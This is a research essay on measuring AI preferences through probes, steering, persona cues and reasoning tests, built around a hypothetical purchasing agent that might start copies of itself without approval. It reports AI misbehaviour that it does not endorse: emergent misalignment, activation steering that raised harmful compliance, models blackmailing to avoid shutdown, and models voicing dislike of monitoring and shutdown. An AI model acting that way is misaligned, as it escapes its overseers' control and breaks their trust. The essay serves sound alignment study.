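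The developer can then check whether the saving affects how the agent classifies starting copies. She asks it in fresh conversations that don't mention the saving whether starting copies counts as spending, and compares the answers with what it writes during negotiations. Suppose it says yes in 95% of the fresh conversations, but in only 40% of the negotiations where copies would save a lot. The saving is then influencing the classification, and she should expect the agent to ask before starting copies when they save little and to start them without asking when they save a lot, while still endorsing the rule.

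## Looking inside the network for values that extend to new options

A developer who can read the purchasing agent's activations can look for a preference before asking the agent to choose, since asking may itself create the preference. She can describe copying to the agent, estimate from the activations how favourable copying is to it, and write down a prediction before she offers any choice. This works only if the network contains an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the system rather than what it is like. Gilg and colleagues give the example of an ice cream, which a system may represent as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive).

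### How researchers read a value and change it

Each layer of the model Gemma-3-27B computes 5,376 activations for every token. A linear probe turns them into a single estimate with a weighted sum:

*μ̂* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

where the *x*s are activations, the *w*s are the probe's weights, *b* is a constant and *μ̂* is the estimated utility. If there were only two activations, 2 and 0.3, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.2, the estimate would be 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9.

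To fit such a probe, researchers first work out a utility for each task from the model's paired choices. They then show the model one task at a time and record the activations at the marker that closes the user's message. Finally, they choose the probe's weights to bring its estimates as close as possible to the utilities, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't fit noise. Because the model sees only one task at a time, the estimate can't come from a comparison it is making at that moment.

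A probe may succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies preference. Researchers can check for this by steering the model. While it reads an option, they add a multiple of the probe's weights to its activations, which raises the option's estimated utility without changing the text. If the network uses the probe's direction when it chooses, it should pick the option more often.

### A preference vector in two models

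Gilg and colleagues took 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted probes on 4,000 of them, used 1,000 to set the penalty and kept 1,000 for testing. They also left out each of 14 topics in turn, fitted the probe on the rest and tested it on the missing topic. These are the correlations between the estimates and the utilities measured from choices:

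| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks left out of the fitting | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Topics left out of the fitting | 0.834 | 0.872 |

If a model likes mathematics, a probe could do well just by recognising mathematics. To test how well content alone predicts the utilities, the researchers fitted another probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. This baseline learned from the same utilities but had no access to the activations of the model whose choices it was predicting. It did worse than the probes on both models, and the gap was larger on the topics left out.

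A stricter test changes what the model values while keeping the task the same. When the researchers added "you adore cheese" or its opposite to the prompt, the change in the probe's estimate for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.86 for tasks that set two likings against each other, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. The researchers also gave the models a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed one sentence from expressing fascination with a subject to expressing dislike of it. The task on that subject showed the largest effect out of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

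The probes also gave different estimates for true and false statements, which are quite unlike tasks. On Gemma, the average estimates were 1.9 standard deviations apart, enough to tell a random true statement from a random false one about 91% of the time if the estimates follow a bell curve. On Qwen, the gap was 1.27 standard deviations, or about 82%. But the text encoder did about as well, so this result provides little evidence about evaluation.

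The researchers steered Gemma by adding a vector to its activations for one task in a pair and subtracting it for the other, at up to 6% of the activations' usual size. Gemma chose a given task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the vector and about 99% of the time when they added it. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Applying the original vector to whole prompts at 5% raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

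Steering moved the share by only about 6 percentage points on Qwen, compared with 94 on Gemma at the same strength, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better. When the researchers deleted the direction from Gemma's activations, its usual choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs. So the direction can determine Gemma's choices, but Gemma can usually make the same choices without it. Even if a developer found a low estimate for copying, something else in the network could still lead the model to choose it.

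The probe could also be picking up the model's estimate of how well it will do. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that fewer than 1% of a layer's activations are enough to estimate, before a model starts answering, whether its answer will be right. Largely the same activations worked for three different sets of questions. If a model prefers tasks it is good at, its preferences would track this signal. The signal can't easily explain the cheese result, though, because telling a model that it adores cheese doesn't make it better at tasks involving cheese.

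### Transfer between personas

Gilg and colleagues then tested whether a probe fitted to the default Assistant would still work when the model played other personas. They wrote prompts for six, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. For all six, the probe predicted the persona's choices better than the Assistant's own utilities did. It should not have done so if it only estimated what the Assistant would like.

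The evil persona is the hardest case because its utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's. The Assistant's probe, applied to the activations under the evil persona, predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243. This is better than the baseline but accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

In a related test, the researchers supplied ready-made replies to 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless versions of them, then read the probe at the end of each reply. This is how far the estimate for harmful replies lay above or below the estimate for harmless ones in Gemma:

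| | As the Assistant | As the evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The words alone therefore don't account for the reversal. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap narrowed without changing sign.

Steering along the Assistant's vector worked under every persona, moving the share of choices from about 5% to about 95% on average. Under the evil persona, Gemma chose harmless tasks when the researchers steered towards them. This is evidence that the vector does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

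The researchers looked for a single set of preferences underlying all the personas and did not find one. They applied one persona's probe to another persona and controlled for the second persona's actual preferences. The probe's estimates correlated much more strongly with the preferences of the persona it came from (0.67) than with the Assistant's (0.29). The correlation with the Assistant's preferences was also not unusually high compared with the correlations for other personas.

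An earlier abstract by Gilg and colleagues described the representation as "largely shared across personas". The later version claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the results better, especially for personas created by training. A probe fitted to Llama-3.1-8B still beat the baseline for 11 characters that other researchers had trained into copies of the model. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, probes failed to transfer in either direction, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. If the firm retrains its purchasing agent, the developer will need a probe that works on the retrained model, and the old one may not.

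### Why this doesn't yet settle the matter

Leaving a topic out when fitting the probe doesn't make it new to the model. Gemma's pretraining included a vast amount of mathematics, and its post-training very probably included some too. The figure of 0.834 suggests that Gemma encodes the value of mathematics in much the same way as the value of fiction. It doesn't show whether Gemma has a value for an option whose combination of properties it has never processed.

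The network computes the signal only when it processes the task, so a single measurement also can't distinguish the dispositional account from the intermediate position, on which stable ingredients combine when the network encounters an option.

Gilg and colleagues' results narrow down when Gemma makes its choice. They ran Gemma on the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. Copying them at any single layer from 28 to 34, out of 62, made Gemma switch its choice more than half the time, but the effect was gone by layer 35. Gemma had apparently largely settled its choice before it wrote its first word, so if it constructs preferences in such simple cases, it does so while reading the prompt.

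The cheese result shows that the estimate also depends on context. In Tversky and Simonson's terms, a probe measures an option's value in one context, *V*(*x*, *S*), and not the part that stays the same in every context, *v*(*x*). A developer would therefore have to measure the values in many contexts and check whether the ranking of the options ever changes.

Models can acquire a preference for something from the circumstances in which they encounter it. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then fed the finished text back in and steered the model's activations towards those typical of pleasant or unpleasant states while it processed the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would rather continue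 in.

The conditions used identical text and differed only in the intermediate results that a model stores for text it has already processed. The models still leaned towards the zone with pleasant steering and away from the one with unpleasant steering, and stronger steering had more effect. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, though not in Gemma-3-27B. In the one family of models studied through training, it emerged mainly when developers trained the model on preferred and rejected replies.

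Nothing about a meaningless label could have determined the ranking in advance, so this is a clear case of a preference that formed only when the system encountered the option. But producing it required an intervention that doesn't occur in ordinary conversation. The result also shows that a developer who reads only the transcript can miss what produced a preference.

### Value estimates on unfamiliar inputs

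Researchers have rarely tested preference probes on truly new options, but they have often tested related tools on unfamiliar material. The most similar tool is the reward model, which developers use in post-training to score replies. A standard reward model applies a linear readout to a language model's activations, using the same formula as a probe, but its training usually adjusts the rest of the network too.

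Such readouts can remain accurate when the wording is new. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained reward models to score replies that agree with a statement higher than replies that disagree, then reworded the replies. Models with a linear readout still ranked every pair correctly. Models that derive the score from the probability of the reply's exact words ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. The linear models no longer had a clear advantage when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

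Accuracy falls more when a model is tested on the preferences of different people from those it was trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained a reward model on one collection of judgements about helpful replies and tested it on another. Its accuracy was 79% on the first collection and 61% on the second. The second collection is harder, which explains part of the drop, since a model trained directly on it reached only 73%. Across all their tests with correctly labelled training data, moving to an unfamiliar collection lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average. The collections also used different judges and criteria, so some of the errors may be disagreements about what is helpful.

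*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on requests from users with differing preferences. The best model picked the right reply from a set of candidates only 49% of the time. In another test, cited in the 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, replacing some words in the replies with random ones cut accuracy from 72% to 66%.

The nearest thing to a new option comes from robotics, where *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to judge how well a robot arm was opening a drawer. Its accuracy at ranking pairs of moments fell from 93% to 51%, about the same as guessing, when the arm was closing the drawer, which the model had never seen. Most of the loss came from recordings of random movements, in which the true reward is nearly always zero. A measure of agreement between the rankings fell only from 0.94 to 0.72 on recordings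 of skilled movements.

Probes for harmful requests have failed more severely. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted one to Gemma-3-27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues steered. Its accuracy was 99.4% on requests like those in its training data and 0% on a different collection of harmful requests. In tests on other models, the researchers replaced the harmful content with harmless content, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these questions, so they had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased.

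Every request in that second collection was harmful, so 0% means that the probe labelled them all harmless. This could happen if unfamiliar wording lowered every estimate by a similar amount. The probe might then still rank the requests correctly among themselves. But when a developer compares copying with the list, only one of the options is unfamiliar, so a shift that affects only unfamiliar options could reverse the predicted ranking.

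Training probes on more varied data helps them generalize. *Latent Undertow* (2026) fitted probes on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th. The best kind of probe gave a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one 92% of the time, compared with 99.8% on familiar data. A probe can also fail even when the network contains the signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that probes for deception transferred almost perfectly when restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen combinations of activations. But the researchers needed labelled examples of the new kind to find those combinations, and nobody has such examples for an option that nobody has tried.

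Good probe results also need checking, because a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing about what the probe predicts. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated an untrained network with random weights. With about 100 activations, a probe could recover the quantities behind the network's input almost perfectly. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that simple averages of word meanings can reproduce some evidence that a model represents emotions, including success on new topics. For the same reasons, Gilg and colleagues' correlations would be weak evidence on their own. Their stronger evidence comes from steering and from the estimates that changed while the task stayed the same.

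### Predicting choices about invented options

None of these studies fitted a preference probe on familiar options and then used it to predict a model's choices about options that combine properties in new ways. A developer could run this test on the purchasing agent.

The researcher would start with properties that the agent has met separately, such as paying with computing time, letting a supplier read its notes, or placing an order that nobody can cancel. She would combine them into options that don't turn up in a search of the training text, such as paying for paper by lending the supplier the agent's own computing time overnight. She needs many of these options to get a precise estimate. If she measured a correlation of 0.8 between predictions and choices on 20 options, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92. With 200 options, the range narrows to between 0.74 and 0.84.

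Next, the developer would fit a probe on familiar purchasing options, under the same instructions the agent will have when deployed. The options may include each property alone but none of the new combinations. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probes on requests to the model, which wouldn't work here, because a user who writes "start copies of yourself" has approved the copies. She should instead use neutral descriptions of what the agent could do, with the same facts about permission in each.

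She would then show the agent each invented option by itself in several wordings, without mentioning a choice. She would use the probe's estimates to calculate how often the agent should choose each option over the list, and write the figures down before offering any choices. She would then offer the choices in fresh conversations and in both orders.

She should also compare the probe's predictions with simpler ones. A text encoder fitted to the same utilities would show how much she could have predicted from the descriptions alone. Adding the values of the separate properties would give a second comparison, to show whether the probe captures how the agent weighs them together. Suppose the list has a utility of 0, while an order nobody can cancel and an order placed by copies each have a utility of −0.5. The sum for an order with both properties is −1, so by the simplified formula used earlier,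 the agent should choose it over the list 16% of the time. If the combination's utility for the agent is actually −2.5, the agent should choose it less than 1% of the time. A probe that gives about −2.5 has captured how the agent weighs the properties together, while one that gives −1 may just be responding to each phrase separately.

The results could come out in several ways:

| Probe's estimates across wordings | Agent's choices across wordings | What it would mean |
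|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady, as predicted | The agent's earlier state was enough to fix the ranking |
| Vary | Vary with the estimates | The agent forms its valuation on contact, and the wording affects it |
| Steady | Vary | The probe reads something that doesn't decide the choice |
| Wrong | Steady | The agent has a ranking, but the probe doesn't extend to it |
| Vary | Vary, but not with the estimates | No sign of a preference about the option |

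The invented options should include many whose properties conflict, because steady, correctly predicted choices support the dispositional account over the intermediate position only in those cases. If the estimates and choices stay steady for these options too, the agent had already settled how it weighs the properties. If they are steady only when the properties agree, the intermediate position is right about this agent.

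If the text encoder predicts the choices as well as the probe does, the choices were predictable in advance, which is what matters for whether a preference existed. The developer would only have learned that she didn't need to look inside the network. If the choices are steady but the probe predicts them wrongly, she could refit it on half of the invented options and test it on the rest. Success would show that the network encodes the value of these options in a form that the familiar options had not revealed.

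As a final check, the developer can try steering. She adds the probe's weights to the activations while the agent reads about an invented option, and sees whether the agent chooses that option more often. If steering works on familiar options but not on invented ones, the agent must be choosing between the invented ones in some other way, and the probe's accurate predictions could be a coincidence of how she built those options. She would learn nothing from a failure on a model like Qwen-3.5-122B, where steering hardly works even for familiar tasks.

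## Testing how far the model's assumed character decides the choice

Gilg and colleagues' probe assigned a different value to the same task when Gemma was playing a different character. If the character affects how a model values familiar tasks, it may also determine how the model responds to an option it has never encountered. On this hypothesis, the purchasing agent has no stored preference about copying. When copying comes up, it infers what the character it is playing would do.

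### Working out who would give this answer

Marks and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To predict how the story continues, a model needs some grasp of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Once pre-training has taught the model to simulate characters, post-training provides evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example pairs a request with a reply and makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. The text of a conversation provides further evidence without changing the weights.

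The simplest version of this idea, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, treats training as an application of Bayes' rule:

*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *c*, *x*)

The probability that the Assistant is character *c*, given that it made reply *y* to request *x*, depends on how probable *c* was beforehand and how likely *c* would be to reply like that. Suppose a model starts out almost sure that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer, and the training examples then show it slipping security flaws into people's code unasked. With invented figures, the probabilities change like this:

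| Character | Chance of adding a flaw | Before training | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 1% | 97% | 45% | 2% |
| Careless | 30% | 2% | 28% | 33% |
| Malicious | 60% | 1% | 28% | 65% |

After two examples, the most likely character is a malicious one, who will also behave differently on subjects other than code. If the users had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the examples would barely have changed each character's probability. Experiments fit this prediction. When researchers train a model on insecure code but reword the requests to ask for it, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

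### Narrow training that changes unrelated choices

The original experiment left the requests unchanged. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, after which the model began to express anti-human views and give violent and deceptive advice in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show it. In a later example, a model named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner, after it had learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes every file in a folder.

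The effect also occurs with traits other than malice. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. After another team trained a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious, the model expressed a desire for autonomy and a dislike of monitoring and shutdown.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on insecure code can't plausibly have taught a model malicious views about medicine, politics and dinner guests, so the model must already have been able to produce them and the training activated them. Researchers have found directions in the model's activations, called persona vectors, that control the change. Adding one makes a model misaligned, and subtracting it suppresses the misalignment. One team also found that training can reduce the model's errors faster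 by shifting a persona vector than by teaching the narrow habit alone.

This supports the dispositional account for characters more than for models. A malicious character's leanings on many subjects seem to exist in the weights before anyone asks, but whether the model answers as that character depends on training and context. If the firm retrained its purchasing agent to bluff suppliers about rival offers, the agent might become more willing to start copies, even if no training example mentioned copies or permission.

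That prediction is less secure than the results about evil characters. Villains are a familiar type, and their attitudes to many subjects go together. Little has been written about people who bluff over the price of office paper, so it is harder to know what else the model would infer about them.

### What models learn from text about AI

If a model infers what the Assistant would do, text about how AI systems behave should affect its choices. Tice and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changing only the text about AI. Besides filtering such text out, they tried adding invented documents in which AI systems behave badly or well, amounting to about 1% of the training text. They wrote these documents around the questions drawn from articles, and wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned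 action this often:

| Text about AI in pre-training | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped even on questions that the documents didn't cover, where the bad examples made no difference. The benefit remained after the models received identical post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about good AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

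OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker effects in a follow-up from March 2026. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents after its ordinary pre-training, and then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the good documents still produced better choices than the bad ones, though the gap was smaller. In conversations on other subjects, the two kinds of document had similar effects. When the models carried out tasks with tools, neither kind made a clear difference on average.

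In the conversations, the model was at least as well aligned with either kind of document as with neither, and sometimes better aligned. This counts against the simple version of the persona account, which predicts that stories about bad AI should make the Assistant worse. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by drawing attention to alignment as a topic. There may also have been too few of them, or the reasoning training may have outweighed their effect. For the purchasing agent, the follow-up matters more than the original result because the agent also reasons and uses tools. A developer shouldn't expect stories about well-behaved AI to determine what the agent does about copying.

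### Teaching a choice or teaching a character

Anthropic has had more success with other kinds of text. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Extra training | Misaligned choices |
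|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's character and values. Training on this advice took 3 million tokens to reach the same rate that training on similar dilemmas reached with about 85 million.

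The team also ran a broader audit of other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas didn't improve the results, whereas the model trained on advice did best overall. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither targeted such dilemmas. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The persona account's explanation is that passing up a chance to blackmail someone reveals little about an AI's character. The AI might be decent, suspect a test, or not have noticed the chance. Thoughtful advice about why blackmail is wrong fits fewer characters, so it gives the model better evidence of which character to play. But the training may instead have taught the model to think about ethics before acting, which could improve its choices whatever character it was playing.

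Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. He co-wrote the paper that set out the persona selection model, but reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the best of many datasets they tried, and their own attempt to train directly on dilemmas also changed behaviour only narrowly. How broadly training changes a particular agent's behaviour depends on how its developers trained it, and they may not know until they test it in situations unlike those it was trained on.

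There are also signs that the trained character doesn't govern everything the model does. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training and treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, in which an AI can be expected to misbehave.

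### Whether something else chooses the character

A rival view is that the underlying network is an agent with its own preferences and only plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues call this the shoggoth view, after an alien monster that people online draw wearing a friendly mask. Just as an actor playing Hamlet could make him argue for higher actors' pay, the network could distort the Assistant's behaviour for its own ends. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the operating system view, on which the network runs the simulation and has no preferences of its own.

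They also describe a position in between, on which training produces a simple mechanism for selecting characters. A model trained to keep users engaged might switch characters until one holds the user's attention, although none of them has that aim. Similarly, the purchasing agent might tend to play a careful clerk when little is at stake and a ruthless dealmaker when savings are large. It would then appear to trade approval against money, but neither character would be making that trade, so a developer who studied each one separately would miss it.

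One experiment shows that a model's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a problem about dice, which the model likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The tendency held across many versions of the message. Before post-training, the model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

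An underlying agent could explain this, but so could traits of the Assistant leaking into everything the model writes. Other evidence counts against a strong shoggoth view. Outside a conversation format, models after post-training mostly continue text much as they did before it, with no sign of goals of their own. Gilg and colleagues looked for one set of preferences beneath all the personas and didn't find it. GLM-4.5's choices before post-training were erratic, as one would expect of a network without a stable character, though Ajayi and colleagues' method probably exaggerated how erratic they were.

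None of this rules out an underlying agent in later systems. Networks can learn to pursue goals without human characters to imitate, as programs that taught themselves chess and Go did. Marks and colleagues think the persona account may become less accurate if developers train models in settings that no human character has faced, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Wholly new options are most likely to appear in those settings.

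If the preference does belong to a character, when it began depends on what a character is. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that a mind consists of the mechanisms that are active whenever a model adopts a given persona. Such a mind would exist across conversations, so the Assistant could have had a preference about copying long before a particular negotiation began. They also consider the view that each stretch of a conversation with a single persona is a separate mind. Some philosophers reject both views in favor of illusionism, which Keeling and Street (2026) discuss in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Illusionists hold that characters are projections in the user's mind and have no desires. They can still ask which option the system will choose and whether its answers are consistent.

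### What a character leaves open

Jane Austen never tells us whether Elizabeth Bennet would marry Mr Collins if his income were doubled, but no attentive reader of *Pride and Prejudice* doubts that she would refuse. Someone writing a sequel, though, could have her prefer either cats or dogs without getting her character wrong. She has a determinate preference about the marriage because she would refuse him in every continuation that fits the book, but she has no preference about pets until a writer gives her one.

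The same reasoning applies to the Assistant, except that the model has to produce an answer whenever someone asks. If the context *x* is compatible with several characters, the probability of copying is an average over them:

*P*(copy | *x*) = Σ_c *P*(*c* | *x*) × *P*(copy | *c*, *x*)

Suppose the context equally fits a careful clerk, who would start copies in 2% of runs, and a loyal secretary, who would start them in 6%. The agent then starts copies in 4% of runs. Its character is underspecified, but its preference for the list is determinate. If the context instead equally fits the clerk and a dealmaker who would start copies in 96% of runs, the agent starts them in 49%. In that case the agent has no determinate preference until a run brings out one of the characters, although each character has a firm one.

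A single character with no view about copying could also produce a figure of 49%. To tell the cases apart, the developer can have the agent make another decision in the same run, such as whether to exaggerate a rival's offer. If the agent exaggerates in the same runs in which it chooses copying, it is probably settling into different characters in different runs. The earlier decision may have created the character instead of revealing it, but in either case the agent had no single ranking before the run began.

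Copying probably falls into such a gap, because Marks and colleagues list the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself among the traits that seldom appear in fiction. The closest human example may be an employee who brings in temporary staff without asking, and the closest fictional example may be an AI that copies itself to escape. A tool description that mentions extra negotiators would suggest the employee, while a description that mentions new processes on other machines might suggest the escaping AI.

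The network can also portray a clear character badly. An author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write chemists who think so too. Likewise, the agent may be playing someone who would always ask before spending the firm's money, yet start copies without asking because the network has missed that they cost money. Such a mistake doesn't show that the character prefers copying.

Developers can try to write the missing part of the character in advance. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. The firm could similarly add documents describing how its agent handles copies. Lindsey's warning applies here, so the developer should test the result in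 situations unlike those in the documents.

### Changing the character while the option stays the same

To measure how much the choice depends on the character, a developer can keep the facts about copying fixed and vary the cues about who the agent is. She crosses each cue with several wordings, so that she can compare their effects. Suppose the agent chooses copying this often:

| Persona cue | Opens with the saving | Opens with the missing approval | Opens with how the tool works |
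|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 6% | 9% |
| A different name | 27% | 14% | 19% |
| Cautious auditor | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Ruthless dealmaker | 88% | 61% | 79% |

The average for each persona is 11%, 20%, 3% and 76%. The share of the variation that the cues explain is

variance of the persona averages / variance of all twelve figures = 820 / 866 ≈ 95%

The wording explains only about 4% of the variation. The result depends heavily on which personas she includes. Without the dealmaker, the cues explain 72% of the variation, yet the agent prefers the list in all nine remaining cells. A high share therefore shows what the choice depends on, but not whether the preference is determinate. To test that, she has to check whether the choice reverses among the characters the agent might take on at work. If a long, heated negotiation can turn the agent into the dealmaker, it has no settled preference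 across those conditions.

Persona cues can also carry instructions. A firm that calls its agent a ruthless dealmaker seems to be inviting it to cut corners, so the agent may start copies of itself because it thinks the firm would approve. The experimenter should state in every prompt that the user hasn't approved copies and wants the agent to ask first. She should also include cues that carry no instruction, such as a new name.

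The opposite problem is that a cue may produce only a superficial role. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish roles from personas, which change a model's dispositions more deeply. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has adopted Voldemort as a persona does not. If telling the agent to be a dealmaker changes its tone but not its choice, the Assistant character may still determine the choice. The developer can check whether the cue also affects other choices, such as whether the agent bluffs.

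Beckmann and Butlin tried a method that avoids both problems because it leaves the text unchanged. In a long conversation, the model Qwen3-32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They shifted the activations stored for its earlier replies towards those typical of the Assistant. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. Its answers to 12 other questions also became more like the Assistant's, moving from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale where 9 means fully in the conscious persona. This was a small preliminary experiment on one model, and it didn't involve choices between options.

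A developer could make the same kind of edit partway through a negotiation and then offer copying. If the agent's choice changes although the text is identical, the character helps determine it. If the choice stays the same while the agent's other answers change, either both characters share the preference or something outside them determines the choice. She could then write an unfinished message in which the user flips a coin between copying and the list, and see which result the model gives a higher probability. A strong leaning would show that the preference also affects text outside the Assistant's own lines, though it could still have come from the Assistant.

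## Comparing choices made with and without deliberation

If the purchasing agent runs on a reasoning model, it can write pages about copying before it decides. That reasoning may reveal a ranking that the agent already had but that a quick answer would miss, or it may create one. A developer can investigate by having the agent choose many times with reasoning off and many times with it on, using the same facts and a fresh conversation each time.

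### What each possibility predicts

If reasoning reveals a preference the agent already had, independent runs should end at the same option regardless of which consideration comes up first. A run that begins with the saving will eventually get to the missing approval, and the agent will weigh the two as it would in any other run. If reasoning creates the preference, the runs should diverge, and their opening lines should help predict where they end.

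Suppose the agent's reasoning begins with the saving in 40% of runs and with the missing approval in the other 60%. The results might look like this:

| | Chooses copying when the saving comes first | When the approval comes first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning uncovers a preference | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Reasoning makes a preference | 90% | 10% | 42% |

With reasoning switched off, either agent might choose copying about 40% of the time. A split among quick answers is therefore poor evidence that an agent lacks a preference, since the comparison may be too hard to settle without reasoning.

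Choices made with and without deliberation can also agree if the agent constructs its preferences when it chooses, since constructed preferences can be stable. Whether the preferences were constructed hardly matters for predicting the agent, because its earlier state was enough to determine the result.

The case is more awkward if an agent reliably chooses the list without reasoning but reliably chooses copying when it reasons. In Dietrich and List's terms, reasoning has changed which properties count. The agent has a settled choice in each condition, and the developer should go by its choice in the condition in which the firm will use it.

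### Reversals between choosing and pricing

People often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. A preregistered experiment in 2026 looked for the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each offering a choice between a better chance of a smaller prize and a worse chance of a larger one. Eight further pairs, in which one gamble was plainly better, served as a check.

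For each of the 36 pairs of gambles, the experimenter asked in separate conversations which gamble the model preferred, what price it would sell the first for, and what price it would sell the second for. The experimenter put these three questions to four models in three prompt formats, at the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and took ten samples of each combination, for a total of 36 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 25,920 calls.

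Let *p* be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and *q* the probability that a model prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. Then

inconsistency = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

The first term covers choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher, as people tend to do. The second covers choosing the riskier gamble but pricing the safer one higher. In the experimenter's example, a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of samples, so *p* is 0.8. It prices the riskier gamble higher 60% of the time, the safer one higher 30% of the time, and both equally 10% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly makes *q* 0.35, and the inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

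Some of that disagreement could be sampling noise. A model that is indifferent between the gambles, and so picks and prices at random, would score 0.5. The experimenter therefore also calculated the minimum disagreement possible under any pairing of the two sets of answers. This minimum is the difference between *p* and *q*, which is 0.45 in the example and would be zero for the indifferent model.

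These are the averages for the main prompt format:

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Least possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

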